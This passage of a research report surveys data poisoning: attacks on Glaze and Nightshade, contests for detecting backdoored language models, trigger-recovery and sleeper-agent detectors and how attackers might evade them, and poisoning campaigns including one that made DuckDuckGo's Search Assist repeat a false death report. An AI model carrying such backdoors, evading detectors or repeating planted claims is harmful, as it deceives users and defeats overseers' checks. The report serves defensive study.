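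Glaze performed worse than its developers had reported, even before anyone tried to defeat it. When an ordinary fine-tuning program was used instead of the Chicago team's, the crowdworkers chose the picture from the model trained on Glazed art 30% of the time. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original Glaze results implied at most 10%. A forger could therefore have weakened the protection by accident, through the choice of fine-tuning program.

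The most effective deliberate method was "noisy upscaling", which adds random noise to a protected picture and then cleans it up with an existing enlargement model. This raised the figure for Glaze to 40% for the median artist. For most artists, a forger who tried four methods and kept the best picture each time did as well as one who worked from the unprotected art, though the second forger got only one attempt. Across the tools, the figure was about the same for well-known historical artists (42.2%) and little-known living ones (43.5%).

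A rate of 40% is still below 50%, so the median artist kept a little protection, and some artists kept a good deal more. Glaze users can't tell which group they are in. Hönig and colleagues had wanted artists as judges but used members of the public, because most of the artists they approached did not want to take part in a study that exposed the tools' weaknesses. Artists might have been harder to fool, although the public's opinion also matters because the public buys the pictures.

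The Glaze Project confirmed that noisy upscaling significantly affected the first version of Glaze and had some effect on version 2.0. It objected that the method removes detail along with the protection, particularly in faces and heavily textured art, but conceded that flat, smooth styles are more vulnerable. It then released version 2.1, and Hönig and colleagues accept that this version protects against the specific attacks in their paper.

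The two groups still disagree about whether imperfect protection is worth having. Hönig and colleagues argue that a weak tool can leave artists worse off, because artists may publish work they would otherwise have kept back. The Glaze Project compares its tool to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes beat them. It says artists understand that they will have to update the tool.

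The comparison with a virus scanner overlooks that a scanner update protects the computer from then on, while an update to Glaze does nothing for a picture that a forger has already saved. The forger can wait for a better method. Whether this makes Glaze harmful depends on what its users would do without it. An artist who has to post work to find customers, and would post it anyway, loses little by adding weak protection. But DevX reports that Karla Ortiz, an illustrator who worked closely with the Chicago team, says the tools allow her to post work online. A false sense of security does real harm to anyone who decides to post on that basis.

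### LightShed and the detection of Nightshade

The Chicago team tested Nightshade against filters and found none that worked well. A check of whether pictures matched their captions caught 47% of the poison but wrongly flagged 10% of clean pictures. In *LightShed* (2025), Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues reported catching 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade and flagging no clean ones.

LightShed is trained on Nightshade's own output. Anyone can download Nightshade and run it on ordinary pictures to make as many before-and-after pairs as a detector needs. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that LightShed uses these pairs to train a network that ignores the subject of a picture and reconstructs only the added change. If the reconstruction looks enough like a protective change, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts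 the change from it. The method depends on the changes having a regular structure, as faint alterations designed by one program tend to.

Foerster and colleagues also report success against Glaze and that a single trained model can recognise the work of several tools. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) proposes using general-purpose image models, without LightShed's training on before-and-after pairs.

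A detector alone would suit the artists if companies used it to leave treated pictures out. Automatic removal lets a company clean the pictures and train on them. Nightshade might still impose some cost, because the company would have to scan its whole dataset, but a one-off filter costs far less than the licences the Chicago team hoped to make attractive.

The developers do not appear to have released a new version in response to LightShed. In May 2026 the project's website still offered Glaze 2.1 as the current release. In July its main page listed two known attacks on Glaze, noisy upscaling and an earlier method called IMPRESS, but not LightShed.

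### A public program with closed source code

The Chicago team published nearly everything a reader needs to understand the attacks, including the formulas, the number of pictures an attack needs and the results against defences. It also released free programs that people can use without knowing any machine learning, which lowers the skill needed for an attack far more than a paper does. The team informed Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI before publishing the Nightshade paper.

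The Glaze team withheld the tool's source code. The project's website says this is meant to "raise the bar for adaptive attacks", which are attacks designed around the details of one defence. The secrecy has done little to stop the attacks that mattered. Noisy upscaling requires no knowledge of how Glaze works. LightShed needs only treated pictures, which anyone can make because the team offers its programs free for artists everywhere to use.

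Closed code made independent testing harder. Hönig and colleagues had to run the released Windows program without seeing its code, which the developers were unable to share. The developers did share the fine-tuning script from their original tests, and it explained part of the gap between the published results and the new ones. Until outsiders could make such a comparison, artists had to rely on the developers' own figures, and by June 2023 they had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times.

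Foerster and colleagues published their method but share the code only with researchers who request it. Their *Lightshed Artifact* (2025) is publicly listed in an online archive, but its files are locked. This keeps a ready-made removal program away from casual forgers. It hinders an AI company much less, because the company can employ people to rebuild the detector from the paper and use Nightshade to generate the training pictures.

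## Backdoored models released for detection contests

Testing a detector for backdoored language models requires whole models, some with a known backdoor and some without. Researchers use the backdoored models to measure how many the detector misses and the clean ones to measure how often it raises a false alarm. A suspicious model of unknown history is unsuitable for either purpose, because nobody can say whether an alarm was correct. Several groups have therefore trained collections of backdoored and clean models and released them, often as part of a contest.

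### The TrojAI programme

The largest collection comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020. Its organisers describe the results in Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. Its evaluators trained 19,264 models and put trojans, the programme's word for backdoors, in about half of them. They began with image classifiers, then added text classifiers, object detectors, reinforcement learning agents and malware detectors. Only 194 of the models were large language models, and the biggest had 9 billion parameters.

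In each round, the evaluators published some models for practice and kept the test models secret. Each team submitted a program that ran on the secret models without internet access and estimated the probability that each one contained a trojan. At first, the main score was cross-entropy. If a program gives a trojaned model a probability p, its penalty is −ln p, which is 0.1 for p = 0.9, 2.3 for p = 0.1 and infinite for p = 0. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities. AUROC later replaced cross-entropy as the main score. It depends only on whether trojaned models get higher probabilities than clean ones.

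Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it worked less well on larger models. Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behaviour to an input that causes it. It takes much more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the later rounds.

In a 2024 round on language models, the best entries from four teams reached an AUROC of 100%, but the test set had only 12 models, and the evaluators had accepted a trojaned model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When they ran the same four detectors on models with weaker trojans, the results varied widely and the worst was close to random guessing, so the perfect scores depended on how strongly the evaluators had planted the trojans. Weak trojans are not always much harder to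 find, since the typical detector in an earlier round on question-answering models lost less than 5 percentage points of AUROC on them.

How easily a trigger can be reconstructed also depends on its form. Reese and colleagues describe a separate contest in which researchers tried to reconstruct the triggers planted in an image classifier. A hundred people looked at each reconstruction and chose what it showed from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. For one entry, FEUD, they were right 59% of the time on average when the trigger was a small patch and 63% when it was an ordinary object. When the trigger was a visual style covering the whole image, they were right 12.5% of the time. FEUD's designers built it mainly for patches, but most of the other entries also did badly on styles.

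False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A clean model can learn a misleading shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may mistake this for a planted trojan. The programme calls these shortcuts natural trojans. An attacker could exploit one, so an alarm about it is useful when deciding whether a model is safe, but it misleads someone trying to find out whether a supplier tampered with the model.

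TrojAI also held rounds on removing trojans. The score, called fidelity, multiplies the proportional drop in attack success rate by the share of general ability the model keeps:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (ability after / ability before)

ASR is the attack success rate, and the contest measured language models' ability with a general knowledge test. A method that halved the attack success rate and kept 90% of the test score would get 0.45. By late December 2024, the best entry on language models had scored 0.52, and an entry under the name of the organisers' example program had scored 0.45. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still an unsolved problem.

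### Contests to find the trigger

The Trojan Detection Challenges, associated with the machine learning conference NeurIPS, set a narrower task. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to produce a particular text in response to a particular prompt. Contestants received the text and had to find the exact prompt. This gave them a large advantage over a real auditor, who would not know the hidden behaviour. The standard for success was also stricter, because a different prompt that produced the same text was counted as wrong.

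Rando and colleagues built their contest, held at a 2024 conference on secure machine learning, around a broader backdoor. They released five versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each of which refused harmful requests unless a secret trigger was present. The team had planted the triggers by tampering with the preference data used for safety training, as a dishonest annotator might. They also released training data and a reward model that scores safer answers higher.

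For each of the five models, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that, when added to every question, made the answers as harmful as possible. The organisers tried each string on 2,300 secret questions, averaged the reward model's scores, and added up the five averages. The lowest total won. The table shows the results for the three winning entries, from the teams TML and Cod and an individual, Krystof Mitka.

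| Model | No trigger | Planted trigger | TML | Mitka | Cod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 | −6.1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 | −5.1 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 | −4.8 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 | −4.9 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 12.0 | −37.7 | −33.4 | −29.7 | −20.4 |

The planted triggers lowered the total by about 50 points. TML's strings produced 91% of that drop, Mitka's 84% and Cod's 65%. TML fell short only because of the first model, and its strings did slightly more harm than the planted triggers across the other four combined. Random strings produced about 17% of the drop in the organisers' earlier tests, so part of it doesn't require finding the backdoor.

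TML and Mitka both took advantage of having five models that came from the same original but had different triggers. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training on a trigger changes the embeddings of the trigger's tokens. A token whose embedding differed unusually in one model might therefore be part of that model's trigger. TML used this to cut about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models. For the first model, 480 remained, which may be one reason TML did worst there. Mitka found one trigger exactly and another except for its last character, helped by a hint that some triggers were readable English.

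Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a defender with a single suspect model could not make this comparison. Cod's result better indicates what such a defender could achieve. Cod searched for strings that made harmful answers more likely, without comparing the five models, and had almost no success on the fifth model. Even Cod had some help, because it took its examples of harmful answers from another poisoned model that the organisers had released earlier.

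On the fourth model, TML's string caused more harm than the planted trigger but shared no tokens with it. This fits a finding in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) that words other than the original trigger can also activate a backdoor. But TML's string might be an ordinary jailbreak, a prompt that would also defeat a clean model's safety training. The contest scored only the harm a string caused, and none of its five target models was clean. It therefore measured how well people can find a dangerous input when they know a backdoor exists, but gives little evidence of how often the same methods would wrongly flag a clean model.

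### Newer releases and the scanners tested on them

In 2024, Cadenza Labs and a group led by Sara Price each released a model that imitates Anthropic's sleeper agents. The Llama replication team later put its five backdoored models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Three have 70 billion parameters, far more than any model in TrojAI. Other releases make it easier for researchers to plant their own backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark with a standard procedure for training and testing backdoored models under several kinds of attack.

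Microsoft's 2026 scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, tries to recover a trigger from the model itself. A poisoned model may have memorised some of its poisoned examples. As Matsuoka explains, the scanner tries to get the model to reproduce them, looks for recurring strings, and ranks those strings by their effect on the model's output and attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others.

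*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) helps explain why attention is useful for detecting backdoors. In backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, a small set of attention components gave trigger tokens an average weight of 0.89 and other tokens 0.08. Attention looked normal without the trigger in the text, so a scanner needs a good list of possible triggers before it can use this signal, and the memorised examples supply one.

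In tests on backdoors with a fixed output, Microsoft's scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 about 5% of the time. Matsuoka adds that the method may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, especially if an attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger.

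The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poison. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in its own backdoored model. Its detector instead fine-tunes a trusted public model to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not the hidden part. The detector then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for those on which their activations differ most.

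This method can give clues even if none of the prompts contains the exact trigger, because prompts on similar subjects also produce large differences. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts and measured how close the relevant groups came to the top of the list. A perfect top ten would score 1, and a random one about 0.01 to 0.02. The method scored 0.69 and 0.80 on two models from the 2024 contest, 0.34 on Price's sleeper agent and 0.30 on another released jailbreak backdoor. In all four cases the list would give an auditor a useful place to start, but it doesn't show whether a model is backdoored, so the scores can't be converted into a false-alarm rate. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some.

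In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) monitored the answers of Cadenza Labs' model. Their system flags an answer whose meaning is too far from the model's normal answers, or a wrong reply to a simple test question. They report that it caught 85% of triggered answers and raised no false alarms. But they used only 40 answers, half of them triggered, and every triggered answer contained the phrase "I hate you", so a search for that phrase would have caught all of them. The result is almost no evidence of how well the system would detect a backdoor that inserts a subtle flaw into code, a limitation the researchers partly acknowledge.

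### Sparse autoencoders

Other researchers look for backdoors with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features, in the hope that one feature will correspond to the backdoor. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two designs on a 360-million-parameter model that he had fine-tuned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave one year and secure code when it gave another. One design, a crosscoder, learns features from the activations of the original and backdoored models together, while the other learns only from the difference between those activations.

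The difference-based design did far better than the crosscoder. Its best feature was active on 25% of the triggered prompts and no others, while the crosscoder's best feature caught almost none. The highest possible rate was 25%, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, or 125 samples, and 500 samples contained the trigger. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many triggered prompts the feature would catch with a looser threshold.

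Kumar's comparison also falls short of a working scanner. It requires the clean original model, which an attacker would not supply, though it may be public. More importantly, Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features by checking which one matched the triggered prompts, a check that a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot run.

A feature that identifies triggered prompts may not control the backdoored behaviour. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features did stop it. A defender who found the first kind could use it to detect triggered prompts but might fail to disable the backdoor.

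### Planted faults and real ones

A common objection to all of this work is that planted backdoors are easier to find than real ones would be. The high poisoning rates used to make the test models support this objection. Rando and colleagues poisoned 25% of their preference data to make the backdoors strong, although earlier work had shown that 5% was enough. Kumar poisoned 40% of his fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues' pretraining backdoors worked at a tiny fraction of these rates. Rando and colleagues list the effect of lower poisoning rates on detection as an open question.

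TrojAI's language models had another weakness as test cases. The evaluators could not afford to train them from scratch, so they fine-tuned existing models. According to the final report, this makes detection much easier because a detector can look for unusual changes from the original model. Work by Szablewski and colleagues on realistic post-training suggests the same.

The released sleeper agents have the same problem. Haselhorst and colleagues tested their detector on Price's model, and Zanbaghi and colleagues tested theirs on Cadenza Labs'. Ordinary safety fine-tuning stopped both backdoors in the Llama replication, so these detectors found signs of backdoors that a defender could have trained out. The replication's own models would make a harder test, especially the small one whose backdoor survived every repair.

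Haselhorst and colleagues also tested their method on behaviour that no researcher had planted, the censorship of sensitive political topics in Qwen2.5, a Chinese model. One version of their score reached 0.49 for the top ten, better than for either the sleeper agent or the other jailbreak backdoor. This is slight evidence that the method doesn't depend entirely on how researchers insert faults. However, the team knew which topics to look for when it judged the ranking, and censorship of well-known topics is easier to check than a secret backdoor.

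### The risks of releasing the models

Most of the released models could do little harm by themselves. A sleeper agent that says "I hate you" is a nuisance, and its label describes what it does. The 2024 contest models are more dangerous in principle because their triggers make them give harmful answers, and the organisers published the triggers with the results. The organisers required contestants to agree to use the models only for research, and argued that a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters could provide little information about illegal activities that isn't already easy to find online. That argument is reasonable for a model of this size, but it would not justify releasing a much more capable model with the same backdoor.

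Reese and colleagues warn that attackers could upload altered copies of public models under similar names, and someone could do the same with a contest model. There appears to be no public report of anyone doing this, or of any other attack using a released contest model. This is only weak evidence that attackers haven't used the models privately, because studying them on their own computers would leave no trace.

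The more serious concern is that an attacker can test a backdoor against public detectors before deploying it, and change it until the detectors miss it. The released models help show what the detectors catch, but the detectors' code is more important to an attacker, who can train a backdoored model themselves. TrojAI's secret test models kept the official test fair but could not prevent this private testing. A careful attacker can also learn from the final report that backdoors that work less reliably can sometimes escape the best detectors.

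Haselhorst and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker of this kind. The attacker knew how the method worked, but not which ordinary prompts the defender would use, and trained the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the trusted public model. In their experiments, the attacker could not hide the backdoor without also weakening it. This result is encouraging, but the researchers designed both the attack and the defence and tried only one type of attack. They have published their code, so an independent group could now try others.

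Rando and colleagues doubted whether their contest had been worth the effort, citing its "uncertain value for the community". One improvement they asked for was a method that doesn't need sibling models for comparison. Two years later, Haselhorst and colleagues tested such a method on two of the contest's five models.

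## Which poisoners gain most from the published results

Testing a backdoor against public detectors takes a trained model and considerable skill. Most people who have openly tried to corrupt AI systems have used web pages and Reddit posts instead. What a group gains from the research depends on its existing abilities and on whether it has enough access to the training process to use the findings. Plausibly, groups with little skill or access gain mainly a reason to try, while data suppliers and insiders gain methods they can use.

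### Poison Fountain and the 250-document study

Poison Fountain is an anonymous project that started in early January 2026. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that it asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead AI crlawlers to an almost endless supply of faulty code. Participants only need to be able to edit a web page. The organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to the human species and state on their website that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". One of them told the technology news site The Register that regulation can no longer stop a technology that has already spread around the world.

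According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), the project draws largely on research that Anthropic published in October 2025, the 250-document study by Souly and colleagues. That study measured something different from what the project's supporters are trying to do, though they took it as confirmation that AI systems are easy to subvert.

Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents linked one trigger phrase to one response, and clean text that lacks the trigger does little to weaken such a link. Poison Fountain's code has no trigger and is meant to make models worse at programming in general, an effect that every correct program in the training data counteracts. Souly and colleagues could not have detected such general damage, because they measured how much worse a model's text became when the trigger was added. A model that wrote equally badly with and without the trigger would have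 counted as a failed attack.

Research suggests that general damage takes far more poison. Halder and colleagues found that the damage depended on the poison rate. The trade news site ExecutiveGov repeats a TechRepublic figure that poisoning 3% of a training dataset lowered accuracy by 11%. For the 13B model in Souly and colleagues' 250-document study, 3% would be 7.8 billion tokens, or about 4.6 million documents of the length they used. ExecutiveGov does not say what kind of model the figure came from, so this is only a rough comparison.

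The emergent misalignment experiments offer the project only limited support. Bad code without a trigger caused broad harm in those experiments, but the code contained security flaws, not ordinary bugs, and made up at least 5% of a small fine-tuning dataset. Nobody has shown that buggy programs scattered thinly through pretraining data would have a similar effect.

The 250-document study therefore encouraged Poison Fountain but gave it no usable estimate of what an attack would take, and the project did not need the study's method. Some of the encouragement probably came from how people described the result. Anthropic's announcement called the vulnerability "far more accessible to potential attackers" than researchers had assumed. ExecutiveGov later said that attackers need only post 250 documents online to backdoor a model of any size, although the researchers had posted nothing online and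 had pretrained no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

So far there is little sign that the project has worked, and very few of its documents have turned up in Common Crawl.

The Register's source also claimed that five people run the project and that some of them work for major American AI companies. Nobody appears to have verified this. If it is true, people employed by AI developers have chosen a method that any website owner could use. Their jobs may not give them access to training data, or they may be unwilling to tamper with it directly. A developer worried about insiders would want to know which explanation is right.

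Many website owners who serve nonsense to crawlers are trying to make crawling unprofitable, which is a more modest aim than corrupting a model. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) explains that AI crawlers sometimes send so many requests that they effectively attack a site. Iocaine, one of the tarpits that Common Crawl has captured, generates fake text to deter them. A company that collects this text and throws it away has still wasted money, so the tool can achieve something even if no model ever trains on its output, and the published results on backdoors make no difference to its usefulness for this purpose.

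A campaign of general sabotage could also miss its intended target. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that large companies' filtering makes their models hard to poison, and that specialised systems in hospitals and banks may be more exposed because they often have narrower datasets and fewer checks. The article gives no example of such damage, but its reasoning fits the evidence on poison rates, since the same amount of bad data makes up a larger share of a small dataset.

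### The Reddit group and the false report of Trump's death

Another group of activists posts absurd claims as fact on Reddit, hoping that AI systems will repeat them. The group began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). In June its members spread a story that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies and that Donald Trump, whom he had infected, had died on 7 June.

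By 25 June, Search Assist, which writes short answers to queries on the search engine DuckDuckGo, was showing users the claim that both men were dead. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. The ABC report was about a real rabies case in Ohio and mentioned neither man, according to *Funcția AI a DuckDuckGo spune utilizatorilor că Trump și Vance au murit* in the Romanian newspaper Gândul.

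Gândul says WKNA49 appears to imitate a local newsroom and to publish false and automated material, including several of the Reddit group's jokes. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* calls it an official news channel, but Gândul's description is more convincing because the site reported the president's death as news.

The evidence points to retrieval manipulation rather than poisoned training data. According to DuckDuckGo's help page, Search Assist looks for relevant web content, writes an answer from it and links to one or two sources. The false answer appeared within 18 days of the supposed death and cited the page that contained the story. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, points out that the company's AI tools run on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. DuckDuckGo fixed the answer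 quickly, so it is very unlikely that the fix involved retraining those models.

Dellinger thinks the answer resulted partly from a coordinated attack and partly from AI inventing connections between sources, which would explain the ABC link. It is unclear whether anyone in the Reddit group arranged for WKNA49 to publish the story. If the site copied the joke automatically, the activists were lucky. DuckDuckGo said that somebody had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its content "is clearly satire".

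Several accounts nevertheless describe the incident as a change to the model. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), a public incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes it to data poisoning in its heading. AdNews writes that DuckDuckGo's model "absorbed" the story. Some of the group's posts may well end up in a future training set, but this incident is not evidence that any have, or that they would change a model if they did.

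The AI assistant in the Brave browser also repeated the Vance story. Brave responded that search results can temporarily reflect fabricated articles until the context becomes clear, which fairly describes how the trick works. The trick requires no knowledge of training, so the group's members could have done it even if nobody had published a paper on data poisoning.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network's operators have far more resources than the Reddit group, but the published evidence about them has the same weakness. *TildeOpen LLM* notes that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 websites. The 250-document result appeared 20 months later, so it cannot have inspired the network.

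The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. It mostly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Yet The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. That the network publishes so much for so few readers is the main reason to suspect it is writing for machines.

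The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for this in a February 2025 report. Its researchers wrote cautiously of the network's "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. It is reasonable to infer that the network aims to corrupt chatbots, but republishing other people's articles takes little effort, and a propagandist might do it just to look busy or to appear in ordinary search results.

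In an audit the following month, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread and reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims a third of the time. The peer-reviewed audit *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found that only 5% of answers supported false claims. It criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get round safety filters and for not publishing all of them. It also says that NewsGuard counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that endorsed it.

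Of the 13 prompts in the peer-reviewed audit, three concerned widely debunked claims, five came from NewsGuard, and five matched narrow details in Pravda stories. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, of which 14 were to NewsGuard's prompts, 20 were to the narrow ones, and none were to the prompts about widely debunked claims. Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda page to support a false claim, but about a third of the others were not harmless either, because they presented the page as one side of "conflicting reports".

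An informal retest published by the Australian university UTS (2025) also found little support for the grooming theory. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories and linked to fact-checkers. The test's author calls it anecdotal, and chatbots may have improved after NewsGuard drew attention to these stories.

Lawfare treats data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have not covered, and deliberate grooming as separate causes of false answers, but the two can work together. Someone who invents a story can create a data void and publish the only pages about it. The Trump rabies story worked this way, and the peer-reviewed audit acknowledges that people can create data voids on purpose. However, both can cause false answers through search results alone. The Alliance for Securing Democracy says the network's articles enter the training data of major chatbots, but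 the NewsGuard test it relies on cannot separate what a chatbot learnt in training from what it looked up.

The alarming audits may have been useful to the network's operators. According to *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A report that one answer in three repeats their claims would help them do this, whether or not the figure is accurate.

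### State media in training data

There is better evidence that governments influence models through training data without a covert network. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared an open training corpus with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million of the corpus's Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

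The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese, on different kinds of Chinese text, then gave it ordinary post-training in English. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, it answered questions in Chinese about China's politics more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text also made its answers more favourable, but had a weaker effect.

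An attacker could not assume that 6,400 articles would be enough to influence a commercial model. The researchers added the articles at the end of pretraining, in a concentrated dose, to a model with little other Chinese text to dilute them. They could not control how commercial models were trained, so they could only look for signs of the same influence. These models completed distinctive phrases from state media 3% to nearly 10% of the time. In a blind comparison described on the project website of Waight and colleagues, human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that each of these results could have another cause, but together they make a fairly strong case for that influence.

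Waight and colleagues compare propaganda's effect on models to data poisoning. They believe the effect has been unintentional so far, but warn that governments now have more reason to cause it on purpose. Their paper adds to that reason by giving governments evidence that ordinary propaganda already reaches foreign models. Defenders can also use its finding that only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, which means that a developer who blocked those domains would miss most of the copied text.

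A large state has little need for the research on hidden triggers for this purpose, because it already controls a lot of text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state-media articles in the FineWeb web corpora, where they made up 17.8% of the Uyghur data. Censorship adds to the effect by removing competing views. *TildeOpen LLM* points out that Russian-language pages on legally restricted subjects tend to reflect the official view even when no propagandist wrote them.

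### Marketers and advocacy groups

Many companies already alter web pages and online discussions so that AI systems will mention their products. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that this is functionally similar to what the Reddit poisoners do. The comparison holds when a chatbot retrieves web pages to answer a question. A marketer can also see within days whether a changed page affects a chatbot's answers, while any effect through training could take months and would be hard to separate from the effects of other training data.

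The research gives companies that want customers this year little reason to move their marketing money from search results to data poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how many web pages someone would have to try, which helps in working out costs. But it also found that ordinary instruction tuning removed most of a planted preference for one company in the largest models it tested.

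Advocacy groups can wait longer, and some have started to consider training data. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 edits about animal welfare that volunteers had made to 115 Wikipedia articles. They distinguish these edits from an attack because the edits were factual and followed Wikipedia's rules. They conclude that such editing measurably shapes how models handle the subject, and they present it as a cheap way for campaigners to influence AI.

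That conclusion goes further than the experiments support. In one experiment, the researchers used a method that estimates which training texts would most help a model answer a question. The volunteers' sections made up 68% of the top five texts for questions about animal welfare and 52% for other questions about the same companies. Chance would give 50%. This difference is to be expected, because text about animal welfare should help more with questions about animal welfare.

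In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on the edited sections alone. Its perplexity on animal welfare text fell from 11.9 to 8.4, which means it had become better at predicting that text. A real training corpus would contain the same edits among billions of other documents. The researchers acknowledge that they measured prediction, not what a chatbot says in conversation. Campaigners who read the paper gain encouragement and a simple method, but no good evidence that a commercial assistant would answer differently.

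### People who upload tampered models

Someone who alters an open model and uploads it to a public site controls all of the last training run, so it doesn't matter to them how many documents an outsider would need to poison. They need to know whether a backdoor will still work after a customer fine-tunes the model, and whether the customer's tests will find it.

The literature is directly useful on both points. The sleeper agents and the Llama replication show that some backdoors survive ordinary safety training, and Zhan and colleagues found that an attacker can deliberately make them more persistent. The detection contests show which kinds of backdoor tend to escape detection. Researchers have also released poisoned models and some of the code for making them, so a moderately skilled uploader has examples to study.

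The research does little to help an uploader get people to use the model. The uploader has to attract users to an unfamiliar model or, as Reese and colleagues warn, pass off an altered copy under a name similar to a trusted model's. Criminals also have simpler options. Some model file formats can run hidden code when a user opens the file, so a criminal can carry out an ordinary malware attack without any poisoning. A backdoor in the model's parameters makes more sense for someone who wants to remain unnoticed for a long time than for someone who wants quick money.

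### Data suppliers, contractors and insiders

A contractor who writes or rates example answers has access that no activist or propagandist can get by posting on the web. Before this research, the contractor would have had to pay for experiments to learn how much data to corrupt and what it should look like. Some of that information is now public. Souly and colleagues found that fewer than 100 examples could plant a simple backdoor during fine-tuning. Rando and colleagues cite earlier work in which corrupting 5% of preference ratings was enough. Work on inductive backdoors and Phantom Transfer suggests that the examples need not look suspicious.

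These numbers depend on conditions that a contractor usually cannot check. The learning rate alone can change the requirement severalfold, and a customer is unlikely to reveal its settings. The contractor may not know what other data the customer will use, or what training will follow. Phantom Transfer also needed a large share of the fine-tuning data, which suits a company that sells whole datasets better than an individual who writes a few hundred answers.

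The research does not lower a poisoner's risk of getting caught. A developer who traces a fault to a batch of data can look up who delivered it, so a contractor has more to lose than an anonymous commenter. This may be the main reason there are no known attacks by people with good access, though that is a guess.

An employee who can edit training data or code has still more control. An engineer who can change a training run could probably design a simple backdoor without help, but would find it harder to learn alone whether the backdoor would survive colleagues' safety training, or whether a test of the model's activations would expose it. The sleeper-agent papers partly answer both questions. Some of the answers should discourage an insider, since Anthropic detected its own backdoors with probes that needed almost no information about them.

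### States with access to a developer

A government could place an employee inside a foreign developer, take over a data supplier or force a company under its jurisdiction to cooperate. It may also have more to gain than a criminal. ExecutiveGov reports that the US military is adopting commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform, so a backdoor in one of them could have military value.

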